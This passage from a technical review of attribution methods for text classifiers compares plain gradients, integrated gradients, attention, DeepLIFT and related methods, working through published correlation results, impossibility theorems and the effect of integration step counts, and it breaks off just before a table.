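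If Mohankumar and colleagues used the same formula as Jain and Wallace, their results are evidence about gradient × input and IG, not about the plain gradient.

### Limits on agreement

Whichever gradient they used, its correlation with attention and that of IG limit how far the two methods can agree or disagree. After subtracting the mean from each set of scores, one can think of the set as an arrow with one coordinate per token. Pearson's r is the cosine of the angle between two such arrows. The angle between the gradient and IG cannot be larger than the sum of their angles to attention, or smaller than the difference. If their correlations with attention are a and b, their correlation with each other must therefore lie between

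ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For the Diversity LSTM on SST, the correlations of 0.83 and 0.79 correspond to angles of 33.9° and 37.8°. The gradient and IG are then at most 71.7° apart, so their correlation is at least 0.31. On the Quora data, the angles are 54.5° and 77.9°. They add up to 132.4°, so the correlation between the gradient and IG could be as low as −0.67.

The published correlations are averages over many texts, but the same limits apply to averages. Suppose that the three sets of scores for a text are standardised to a variance of 1, and that r is the correlation between the gradient and IG. A weighted sum of the gradient, IG and attention, with weights u, v and w, has the variance

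u² + v² + w² + 2uv·r + 2uw·a + 2vw·b

A variance cannot be negative, whatever the weights, and this requirement is equivalent to the limits above. The variance is linear in r, a and b, so replacing each correlation with its average over the same texts cannot make it negative.

Mohankumar and colleagues did not calculate these limits. Applying the formula to their averages gives the following ranges for the correlation between gradients and IG:

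| Dataset | Vanilla LSTM | Diversity LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SST | −0.11 to 0.99 | 0.31 to 1.00 |
| IMDB | 0.10 to 0.98 | 0.41 to 0.98 |
| 20 Newsgroups | −0.06 to 1.00 | 0.44 to 0.85 |
| SNLI | −0.53 to 0.97 | −0.70 to 0.96 |
| Quora Question Pairs | −0.99 to 0.97 | −0.67 to 0.92 |

In the Diversity LSTM, the two methods must agree to some extent on average on the three single-text datasets, though individual texts could still have negative correlations. In the vanilla LSTM, positive agreement is barely guaranteed on IMDB and isn't guaranteed on the other datasets.

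For the pair tasks, the ranges are too wide to be useful. They are wide only because neither gradients nor IG correlates strongly with attention there, so they are not evidence that the two methods disagree on pairs.

If the parts of the gradient and IG scores that are unrelated to attention are also unrelated to each other, the correlation between the two methods is ab, the middle of the range. For the Diversity LSTM, this rough estimate is 0.66 on SST, 0.69 on IMDB and 0.64 on 20 Newsgroups, but only 0.13 on SNLI and 0.12 on Quora. The true values could well be higher, since both methods use derivatives of the same network and probably have more in common than their relation to attention.

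The upper limit of 0.85 on 20 Newsgroups is the only one that rules out very close agreement, and it may be based on an error. It depends on the large gap between the correlations with attention, 0.96 for gradients and 0.67 for IG, but the Jensen–Shannon divergences from attention are almost the same, at 0.06 and 0.07. If the true correlation for IG were above 0.67, the lower limit would also rise, so the conclusion that the methods agree to some extent would still hold.

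Differences in method may explain why a correlation of at least 0.31 is guaranteed on SST, while *Evaluating Explanations* directly measured an overlap of only 22% between the top tokens of the plain gradient and IG for sentiment. Normalising the scores into a distribution must have removed the signs from IG, since a distribution has no negative values, and this eliminated one source of disagreement. Pearson's r also uses the scores of all the tokens rather than the top tenth, and the models were different.

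### Gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace's measurements show how misleading a comparison through attention can be. They trained bidirectional LSTMs, which read a text in both directions, and used Kendall's tau to compare three scores for each word: its attention weight, their version of gradient × input, and leave-one-out, which is the change in the predicted probabilities when the word is removed. None of their figures involves IG or the plain gradient, so they are indirect evidence about both.

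Attention correlated only weakly with the other two scores:

| Dataset | Attention and gradient × input | Attention and leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38 to 0.40 | 0.33 to 0.34 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.31 |
| AG News (business or world) | 0.35 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.35 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| SNLI | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.43 to 0.44 |

The ranges cover the different predicted classes. Gradient × input and leave-one-out agreed more with each other than either did with attention. Their tau with each other was on average more than 0.2 higher than the tau between attention and leave-one-out, which puts it at roughly 0.5. Gradients and IG could likewise agree more with each other on the Quora data, where both correlate poorly with attention.

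SNLI was the only exception to this pattern. Attention matched leave-one-out better on SNLI than on any of the single-text datasets in the table, so gradient × input had less room to improve on it. The exception therefore does not mean that gradient × input failed on sentence pairs.

Jain and Wallace's gradient calculation may also have contributed. They held the attention weights fixed, so their score leaves out any effect a word has by changing the attention. Leave-one-out includes this effect because the network computes new attention weights for the shortened text. The omission matters more if a model relies heavily on its attention weights.

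With a simpler network, which processes each word separately before taking the weighted average, the tau between attention and gradient × input rose to between 0.65 and 0.77 on the four single-text datasets and to between 0.53 and 0.59 on SNLI. This is expected from the factor αₜ in the derivative, because without an LSTM to mix information from different words, a word's attention weight directly multiplies its gradient.

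Mohankumar and colleagues chose Pearson's r over tau because of the noise from unimportant words, the same reason Jukić and colleagues later gave. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this problem, but point out that the noise should have lowered the correlation between gradient × input and leave-one-out too. The same problem seems to arise with newer language models. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares IG with the effect of removing tokens in Gemma-4-E4B-it and a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters. The correlation was lower when the comparison included every token, probably because most tokens had low scores, which noise affected more. This evidence is again only indirect, since it does not involve the plain gradient.

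### Single texts and pairs

How much a model relies on attention differs greatly between single texts and pairs. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, tested this with recurrent networks much like Jain and Wallace's. They replaced the learned attention weights with equal weights during both training and testing, and in another test they shuffled the learned weights after training. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points:

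| Dataset | Accuracy with learned attention | Equal weights | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4% | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| IMDB | 90.7% | −0.8 | −5.1 |
| AG News (business or world) | 96.4% | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| SNLI | 75.7% | −41.8 | −41.0 |
| MNLI | 61.1% | −26.6 | −27.6 |

Vashishth and colleagues argue that in tasks with a single text, attention is only a gate, a learned factor that scales each hidden state. In tasks with a pair of texts, the weights on one text also depend on the other, which the researchers see as a reason to trust the weights as explanations.

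The large drops on SNLI and MNLI are weaker evidence for this than they look. In the model that Vashishth and colleagues describe, the classifier receives only the weighted average of the premise's hidden states, so the hypothesis can influence the prediction only by changing the attention weights. Making the weights equal removes that influence, and accuracy falls to about 34%, which is what guessing among three labels would achieve. The experiment shows that information from the hypothesis passes through the attention weights, but not that the words with the highest weights are the most important.

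Vashishth and colleagues also conclude that attention correlates with measures of importance on pairs but not on single texts. Mohankumar and colleagues instead found higher correlations on single texts than on pairs. The two results are compatible because the groups measured different things. Vashishth and colleagues compared how much the output changed when they removed the word with the highest attention weight and when they removed a random word. Removing one word may change the output little, as with "superb" and "brilliant", even if attention and gradients rank the words in much the same order.

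Their results suggest that products of attention weights and hidden states could make the plain gradient and IG disagree on pairs. The pair model's output depends on these products, in which the attention weights carry information from one text and the hidden states carry information from the other. The single-text models contain such products too, but those models lose at most one percentage point of accuracy without learned attention weights, so the products probably matter less there.

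This reasoning may not apply to BERT, which uses attention in every layer and reads both texts of a pair together. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled BERT's attention weights, accuracy fell substantially on single texts as well as on pairs.

### The missing figure for paraphrase

No published study seems to have directly measured agreement between the plain gradient and IG on paraphrase data, including the common datasets Quora Question Pairs, MRPC (pairs of sentences from news articles) and PAWS (pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning). The experiments by Jain and Wallace and by Vashishth and colleagues did not include a paraphrase dataset.

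Results from Quora might not apply to PAWS. A model can often recognise that two Quora questions differ because one contains a word with no counterpart in the other, and the plain gradient and IG could then both give that word a high score. In a PAWS-style pair such as "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog", only the word order differs. No single word obviously stands out, so the two methods could easily score different words highest.

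Mohankumar and colleagues also found that, on paraphrase data, they had to remove many hidden states before the prediction changed, even when they started with those with the highest attention weights. They suggest that the model needs the whole sentence. If so, the evidence is spread over many words with similar scores, and small differences between two methods can change the ranking a lot.

The agreement between gradients and IG on the Quora data should be easy to measure directly. Mohankumar and colleagues published their code, as did Bouwman, Li and colleagues (2021) for their reproduction, *[Re] Reproducibility study*. The original experiment already computes gradients and IG for the same questions, so a researcher would only need to correlate the two sets of scores and check which kind of gradient the code uses.

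## How the model and the difficulty of a text affect agreement

Two linked studies kept the attribution methods fixed and varied the model, the task and the text. They compared integrated gradients with DeepLIFT and variants of SHAP, not with the plain gradient. Their correlations are therefore indirect evidence of how much the plain gradient and IG agree, but they are the best available clues to why agreement varies.

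### What DeepLIFT computes

DeepLIFT approximates IG in a single backward pass by using each unit's average slope instead of its derivative. To get that slope, it runs both the text and the baseline through the network and divides the difference between the unit's two outputs by the difference between its two inputs. It then multiplies the result for each input by the difference between that input's values in the text and the baseline. In the saturation example, min(x, 1) at x = 2, it gives x a score of 1, as IG does.

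To illustrate why this shortcut fails on products, such as those in an LSTM's gates, Ancona and colleagues use the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). At the point (2, 1), with a baseline of zeros, its value is 1 and the methods give these scores:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 2 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | 1 | 1 |
| IG | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The input to the first ReLU rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its average slope is 1/2. The second ReLU has a slope of 1. For the multiplication, DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative, which is the final value of the other factor. It therefore gives x₁ a score of 2 × 1/2 × 1 and x₂ a score of 1 × 1 × 1, which add up to 2, twice the function's value. IG averages the gradients along the path, where both factors are small most of the way, and its scores add up to 1.

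Sarpong and Commey list conditions under which DeepLIFT and integrated gradients coincide for small differences between text and baseline. The network must contain only linear layers and nondecreasing functions that act on one unit at a time. DistilBERT does not meet these conditions because it uses attention and because its skip connections add a layer's input to its output.

A low correlation between IG and DeepLIFT suggests that the network's derivatives change along the path in ways that one slope per unit cannot capture. The plain gradient, which is the derivative at the text itself, is then also unlikely to match the average along the path. But a high correlation is not evidence that the plain gradient agrees with IG. For example, on a linear classifier of averaged embeddings, DeepLIFT and IG are identical, while the plain gradient gives every word the same score.

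### Two models on five datasets

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Michael Neely, Stefan Schouten and colleagues (2022) used a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) with attention and DistilBERT. They trained three copies of each model on each of five datasets and computed attributions for 500 test examples per copy, with padding tokens as the baseline. The table shows the mean Kendall's tau between IG and two other methods:

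| Dataset | BiLSTM: DeepLIFT | DistilBERT: DeepLIFT | BiLSTM: LIME | DistilBERT: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (sentiment) | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| MNLI (inference) | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Quora (paraphrase) | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| SNLI (inference) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

Agreement between IG and DeepLIFT is lower for pairs than for single texts on the BiLSTM, but not on DistilBERT. On the BiLSTM, the average tau is 0.80 for single texts and 0.35 for pairs. On DistilBERT, it is 0.10 for single texts and 0.12 for pairs, and the highest value is on MNLI, a pair task. Replacing the BiLSTM with DistilBERT lowers tau by 0.70 on single texts but by only 0.22 on pairs, where tau was already lower.

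These figures are averages, and agreement varies a lot from text to text. For DistilBERT on SST-2, tau between IG and DeepLIFT has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.19. If the values are roughly normal, tau is negative for about 40% of sentences, which means the two methods order more pairs of words oppositely than alike.

Some of the drop on DistilBERT may come from DeepLIFT breaking down rather than from IG. The LIME columns provide a check, because LIME uses no derivatives and is not affected by products. The change of model lowers the average tau between IG and LIME by 0.38 on single texts and 0.11 on pairs, about half as much as between IG and DeepLIFT. IG therefore seems to agree less with other methods on DistilBERT generally, but the drop is smaller than the DeepLIFT figures suggest.

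The BiLSTM results show that dependence on attention cannot be the only reason agreement falls on pairs of texts. In the SNLI model of Vashishth and colleagues, accuracy collapsed without learned attention weights because information from one of the texts could reach the classifier only through them. The BiLSTM here gives its classifier both texts, and using equal attention weights lowers its accuracy by less than one percentage point on each pair task, yet agreement still falls on pairs.

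Another candidate is the classifier's input. For a pair, it receives a vector for each text, the absolute difference between the two vectors, and their product, coordinate by coordinate. A simple function shows what adding a product can do:

f = x₁·x₂ + 0.8·x₃

At (1, 1, 1), the plain gradient, gradient × input and DeepLIFT all give (1, 1, 0.8), which ranks x₃ last, but IG with a zero baseline gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.8), which ranks it first. The order changes because IG halves the scores of x₁ and x₂, the factors of the product, and leaves the score of x₃, the linear term, unchanged. The product alone would not change the order, since both its factors are halved.

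### The same architecture, trained differently

Jukić and colleagues deliberately chose the same two kinds of model as Neely and colleagues. On DistilBERT, they found similar agreement between IG and DeepLIFT, with a tau of 0.10 on SST-2 and 0.13 on IMDb. On the BiLSTM, they found lower agreement, with a tau of 0.35 on SST-2 and 0.28 on IMDb, compared with Neely and colleagues' 0.87 and 0.73.

Both groups used the Captum library and the same BiLSTM design, but with different pretrained word embeddings and hidden state sizes. Jukić and colleagues also removed punctuation and trained for five passes through the data, while Neely and colleagues allowed up to 40. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters. On SST-2, tau differs by 0.52 between the two groups' BiLSTMs, twice the difference between the BiLSTM and DistilBERT within the later study. The direction of the model effect is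 therefore better established than its size.

A tau of 0.87 is also hard to reconcile with Ancona and colleagues' finding that DeepLIFT diverges from IG on an LSTM. The implementation may explain the discrepancy. If a program uses ordinary derivatives inside the LSTM, its DeepLIFT score is close to gradient × (input − baseline). A high correlation with IG would then mean that the network behaved almost linearly on short film-review sentences, which would count against the plain gradient.

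### Pearson's r against Kendall's tau

The disagreement may also depend on the measure. Jukić and colleagues make the case against tau with a toy example, in which two methods explain why a classifier labels a sentence positive:

| Method | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

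The two methods order the six pairs of words that include "great" the same way and the other 15 pairs in opposite ways, so Kendall's tau is (6 − 15)/21, or −0.43. However, Pearson's r is 0.99, and any reader would say that the methods agree.

The example also shows a weakness of Pearson's r. The 0.99 depends entirely on "great", and without that word the correlation of the remaining scores is −1. The high correlation is what a user wants if one word decided the prediction. But if several words contributed about equally, one extreme score could hide a disagreement about the others.

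On trained models, Jukić and colleagues found consistently higher values for Pearson's r. Besides the SST and IMDB reviews and the TREC questions, they used SUBJ, a dataset of film snippets that a model sorts into subjective and objective ones. These are the correlations between IG and DeepLIFT:

| Dataset | BiLSTM: tau | BiLSTM: r | DistilBERT: tau | DistilBERT: r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
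| SST | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| TREC | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| IMDB | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

They interpret the higher values of r as a sign that tau penalizes trivial differences among words of similar importance. But the two measures have different scales. If two sets of scores are jointly normal, tau equals (2/π)·arcsin r, which is smaller than r when r is between 0 and 1. An r of 0.64 then corresponds to a tau of 0.44, and an r of 0.54 to a tau of 0.36. These are almost exactly the values for the BiLSTM on SUBJ and SST, so the difference in scale is enough to explain the gap on those datasets. On IMDB, an r of 0.60 corresponds to a tau of 0.41, well above the measured 0.28, so noise among unimportant words probably matters in these longer reviews.

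Neely and colleagues also tried Pearson's r and report results similar to those for tau. The two groups' results on DistilBERT do not really conflict, since an r of 0.20 to 0.27 is still low. Changing the measure only makes the disagreement between the two gradient methods look smaller.

### Penalties that raise agreement

Mohankumar and colleagues had raised the correlation of attention with gradients and IG by penalising conicity, the similarity of a text's hidden states to one another. Jukić and colleagues tested whether this penalty also makes attribution methods agree with each other. They compared it with another penalty, called tying, which is the average squared distance between each token's hidden state and its own embedding. The table shows Pearson's r, averaged over all pairs of four methods (IG, Gradient SHAP, DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP, which is based on DeepLIFT):

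| Dataset | BiLSTM: no penalty | BiLSTM: conicity | BiLSTM: tying | DistilBERT: no penalty | DistilBERT: conicity | DistilBERT: tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| SST | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| TREC | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| IMDB | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Tying raised agreement in all eight cases. The conicity penalty raised it in five and lowered it for the BiLSTM trained on IMDB. Neither penalty reduced the test F1 score by more than 0.03.

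The average correlations for the BiLSTM without a penalty are somewhat inflated because one of the six pairs, DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP, had a correlation of 1.00 regardless of the network's behavior. Without that pair, the average on SST would be 0.58 instead of 0.65.

Jukić and colleagues conclude that disagreement between attribution methods and unfaithful attention both arise because hidden states represent the whole text more than their own tokens. A simpler explanation is that tying each hidden state to its token's embedding makes the network more nearly linear. If every hidden state in the BiLSTM equalled its token's embedding, the LSTM would contribute nothing, and the classifier would see only a weighted average of word embeddings. With nearly constant weights, this is the linear classifier on which IG and DeepLIFT must agree.

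The two readings imply different results for the plain gradient. If tying separates the evidence of different words, the plain gradient should also agree better with IG. But if tying works by making the network linear, the gradient norms of different words should become more alike, so ranking words by them should become less informative. The experiment did not include the plain gradient, so it tested neither possibility.

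### Easy and ambiguous texts

One might expect methods to agree best on texts that the model finds easy. Jukić and colleagues found the opposite. They called a text easy if the model classified it correctly after all five passes through the training data, ambiguous if it did so after two or three, and hard if it never did. These are the average values of Pearson's r over all pairs of methods:

| Dataset | Easy | Ambiguous | Hard | Easy, with tying | Ambiguous, with tying | Hard, with tying |
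|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| SST | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| TREC | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| IMDB | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The published table has no model label, but its results are almost certainly from DistilBERT, because the BiLSTM's overall averages, between 0.52 and 0.72, are higher than the average for any of the three groups without a penalty.

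Jukić and colleagues suggest that an easy text contains so much evidence for its class that small changes barely affect the prediction. The network is then flat around the text, so methods based on derivatives get little information. As evidence, they measured the norm of the derivative of the network's text representation with respect to the input embeddings. This norm tended to be smaller for texts that the model classified confidently and larger for texts near the decision boundary. Across the four datasets, its correlation with the model's average confidence in the correct class was between −0.32 and −0.46, and its correlation with closeness to the decision boundary was between 0.39 and 0.61.

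The results with tying can be used to test whether flatness causes the low agreement on easy texts. Tying almost removes the relationship between the gradient norm and confidence, leaving correlations between −0.11 and 0.05. If flatness were the cause, tying should also have removed most of the gap in agreement between easy and ambiguous texts. But the gap, averaged over the datasets, was 0.14 without tying and 0.13 with it. Flatness, at least as measured by the gradient norm, therefore cannot explain most of the gap in the models with tying.

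There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. Flatness affects agreement only if it varies across words, as in the "masterpiece" example, and the overall size of the gradient does not show whether it varies.

On every dataset, agreement was lower on hard texts than on ambiguous ones. Hard texts are those for which the model consistently assigns a low probability to the correct class. Since all four tasks have two classes, the model is confident in the wrong class on these texts. This suggests that the model's certainty affects agreement more than the difficulty of the text does.

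Signs may offer a better explanation than flatness. In an easy text, most of the important words count towards the same class. In an ambiguous one, some count for it and some against it, which spreads signed scores further apart and makes a correlation less sensitive to small differences. Suppose that two methods score four words:

| Text | Scores by method A | Scores by method B | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|---|
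| All four words favour the class | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 0 |
| The second and fourth count against it | 0.5, −0.4, 0.5, −0.4 | 0.4, −0.5, 0.5, −0.4 | 0.99 |

The scores from plain gradients and integrated gradients never differ by more than 0.1 on any word in either text, but their correlation is zero in the one-sided text and almost perfect in the mixed one.

If this happens in real texts, the result will not carry over to the plain gradient, because a gradient norm has no sign and so cannot benefit from the wider spread. Ambiguous texts also contain more words that IG scores as negative and the norm scores as positive, like "overlong" in "charming overlong film". The plain gradient and signed IG might therefore agree less on ambiguous texts than on easy ones.

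### Agreement as a test of an explanation

Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights should correlate with other measures of importance to count as an explanation. Other researchers then presented higher agreement as evidence that they had made attention more faithful. Neely and colleagues call this practice "agreement as evaluation" and want researchers to stop using it for attention.

Critics of using rank correlation to evaluate explanations give three reasons. First, if established methods hardly correlate with each other on DistilBERT, it is unreasonable to demand that attention correlate with them. Second, methods can highlight similar words and still have a low correlation. In one SST-2 sentence, nearly every method except integrated gradients highlighted the word "technically", but the average tau across methods was 0.01. Third, the evaluation requires assuming that each prediction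 has one ideal ranking of words. In an inference pair, two words may contradict each other, and it isn't clear which of them should rank higher.

Jukić and colleagues accept the problem with tau and therefore prefer Pearson's r, but they still defend agreement as one piece of evidence among several. The alternatives also have faults, since deleting words produces unnatural texts and planting clue words shows only how a method ranks those words. They concede that the test assumes most methods are close to the truth, which they cannot verify.

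Two importance rankings for the same prediction can differ and both be correct, because "importance" has more than one meaning. Jukić and colleagues reason instead that a trained model can have only one importance ranking for each decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one of them must be unfaithful.

Ancona and colleagues found such a case in an image of a handwritten zero. Occlusion scored the strokes highly, while IG also gave high scores to the empty space in the middle. Removing pixels in occlusion's order of importance changed the output faster at first, because its top-ranked pixels had the largest individual effects. After about 20 pixels, using IG's order changed the output more, because the pixels it ranked highly had a larger combined effect.

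Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that a disagreement between two methods is informative about a model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path, a way of altering the input, and a definition of an absent feature. Before calling a disagreement substantive, they would check that both methods explain the same output for the same units of text, compare their baselines, and estimate each method's numerical error.

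A single disagreement between the plain gradient and IG may reflect only their different definitions, since the plain gradient has no baseline or path. But a change in agreement from one model to another can reveal how much the models' behaviour differs. When Neely and colleagues replaced a BiLSTM with DistilBERT on SST-2, they used the same methods and the same kind of baseline, and tau fell from 0.87 to 0.05, so the drop must have come from the change of model.

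Instead of measuring agreement, Neely and colleagues recommend that people check whether explanations fit their intuition for the task, possibly alongside other diagnostic tests. This would replace an imperfect test of faithfulness with a test of plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg warn against.

### Impossibility results

Mathematical results support the view that no method can serve every purpose. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers users who want to know how a small change to one feature of an input would affect the model's output. Its main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including IG and SHAP. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would have got alone.

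Plain gradients and IG can disagree even when a model has only one feature. Suppose the feature is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, and two models both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. The first model's output rises steadily between the two points, while the second's climbs to 2 at the halfway point and then falls steadily to 1. Because of completeness, IG gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. The plain gradient at the input is 1 in the first model and −2 in the second, since increasing the feature slightly would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

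Bilodeau and colleagues proved that flexible model classes, including reasonably large neural networks, always contain such pairs. If a rule guesses the model's local behaviour from a complete and linear attribution alone, its worst-case success rates on the two kinds of behaviour add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. By contrast, the signed gradient can reliably show whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature.

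When a function saturates, the plain gradient can miss an input's effect that IG captures. At x = 2, the gradient of min(x, 1) is zero, just as it is for a constant function, whereas IG is nonzero for any baseline below 1.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so attribution methods may do better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks on eight tabular and image datasets. They checked whether attributions could show in which direction to change a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. IG and SHAP did little better than guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. The experiments did not include text, where even a small step in an embedding usually leads to a point that does not correspond to a word.

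The theorem does not imply that methods must disagree, although Sarpong and Commey summarise it as proof that no method can combine linearity, completeness and a form of faithfulness, and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable. The proof constructs models for which every complete and linear method gives a feature exactly the same score, whatever the model's behaviour near the input. IG and SHAP would agree perfectly on that score, but neither would reveal the behaviour. The theorem is therefore a stronger reason to distrust agreement than to object to disagreement.

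*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses conflicts between models rather than between methods. It shows that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is stable if it does not depend on which of several models is explained, and complete if it orders every pair of features. "Complete" does not refer here to the sum of the scores.

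Suppose that "superb" and "brilliant" nearly always occur together in the training reviews. One training run might produce a model that relies more on "superb", and another an equally accurate model that relies more on "brilliant". No single ordering of the two words is faithful to both models, so a ranking must either change with the model or leave the pair undecided. This may be part of why Zafar and colleagues found different top words in two versions of the same classifier, but it does not show that two methods must disagree about one fixed model.

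### Why related methods can share errors

Agreement adds credibility only if the methods are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Suppose that one word in a 20-word text decided the prediction, and that each of two methods has a 60% chance of ranking it first. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other words, the methods will rarely pick the same wrong word, so when they agree, they will be right 98% of the time. If the second method instead effectively repeats the first one's calculation in half of all texts, they will agree much more often, but will be right only 70% of the time when they agree.

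The results of Neely and colleagues on DistilBERT suggest that shared calculations matter a great deal. Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP both aim to approximate Shapley values, but the first builds on IG and the second on DeepLIFT. The table shows the range of tau over the five datasets:

| Methods | What they share | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| IG and Gradient SHAP | derivatives along a path | 0.39 to 0.55 |
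| DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP | average slopes of units | 0.45 to 0.60 |
| Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP | the aim of approximating Shapley values | 0.04 to 0.18 |

Agreement was moderate between methods with similar calculations and very low between the two with the same aim. If an unsuitable baseline caused IG to score a word too high, Gradient SHAP could easily do the same with a similar baseline, and their agreement would make the wrong score look correct.

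Two methods may also agree because they were built to satisfy the same axioms, rather than because both identify what the model used. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the standard axioms, such as completeness and linearity, tend to lead to similar attributions.

The plain gradient does not satisfy completeness and uses no baseline, so it cannot repeat an error that comes from IG's baseline. But both methods rely on derivatives with respect to embeddings, and the plain gradient is computed at the text itself, which is the end point of IG's path. Both also give each token a single score, which cannot show that the prediction holds if either "superb" or "brilliant" is removed but changes if both are. Agreement between IG and a method that deletes words would be less likely to result from errors in the derivatives, but it could still reflect the limits of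 a single score per word.

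## How the settings of integrated gradients change the result

Integrated gradients (IG) needs a baseline, a path and a number of steps, none of which the plain gradient uses. Changing any of them can change the IG scores but not the plain gradient, so any measure of agreement between the two methods applies only to the IG settings used. Researchers have varied all three settings but have not measured how similar the resulting rankings are to the plain gradient's, so their results are only indirect evidence about agreement.

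### From one step to many

When Bastings and colleagues approximate IG's integral by a sum, they place the m points at 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1 of the way from the baseline x′ to the input x, so the last point is the input itself. With m = 1 only that point is left, and the score is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

This is gradient × (input − baseline). The formulas that Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give for the two methods coincide in the same way. As m grows, the derivative at the input counts for only 1/m of the average, and the rest comes from elsewhere on the path. (Some programs place the points differently. The Gauss–Legendre rule, for example, puts a single point halfway along the path.)

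In the "masterpiece" and "pleasant" example, min(x₁, 1) + 0.2·x₂ at (2, 1), the scores should add up to 1.2 with a baseline of zeros.

| Steps | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum | Completeness error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 83% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 17% |
| 101 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 1.19 | 0.8% |

With one step, integrated gradients ranks "pleasant" first, as the plain gradient does. With four or more steps, it ranks "masterpiece" first, and tau between the two methods falls from 1 to −1.

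The perfect result for four steps is partly luck. The second of the four points falls exactly where the function bends, and the table uses the slope before the bend, which is 1. Using the slope after the bend, which is 0, would give x₁ a score of 0.5 and produce a completeness error of 42%.

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the completeness error equals the numerical error of the integral. But completeness error measures only the error in the sum of the scores, and errors in individual scores can cancel. For min(x₁, 1) + ReLU(x₂ − 1) at (2, 2), the exact scores are (1, 1). One step gives (0, 2), which also adds up to 2, so the completeness error is zero.

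### How many steps a text needs

Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (*The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, EACL student workshop, 2024) measured the completeness error on text classifiers, using the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on AG News, 20 Newsgroups and SST-2. They tested 100 texts for each combination of model and dataset. Their baseline was the vector for which the model's outputs were most evenly spread over the classes. They divided the error by the change in output between baseline and text, and defined the ideal number of steps for a text as the first that brought this relative error within 5%.

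The ideal number of steps varied widely between texts, even for one model and one dataset. For BERT-large on AG News, about 60 of the 100 texts needed no more than 100 steps, while two still had errors above 5% after 1,000. Some texts had errors above 700% even with 5,000 steps. Errors this large may partly reflect a small denominator, since the percentage becomes very large when the model gives nearly the same output for the baseline and the text.

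More steps did not always reduce the error. Makino and colleagues explain that the derivatives are close to zero along most of the path and large only in a narrow stretch, whose position and width differ from text to text. A grid of points can miss this stretch or hit it by chance. In one text, the error was largest with 270 steps and smallest with 870.

The error can rise again as steps are added, so the first number of steps that brings it within 5% may not be enough. In the example above, two steps give the exact total and would count as ideal, but five steps give an error of 17%. Makino and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps for each text until the error settles. This method is less likely to stop at a number of steps that gives a small error only by chance.

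Some later work adjusts the number of integration steps. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 of its baselines and 2,048 for the other five. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models but 1,000 for Qwen, where the error fell more slowly.

### Step counts and differences between datasets

If narrow stretches of large derivatives are more common in one dataset than in another, a fixed number of steps could make IG less accurate there and create an apparent difference in agreement. This table shows how many of the 100 texts still had an error above 5% after every number of steps up to 1,000:

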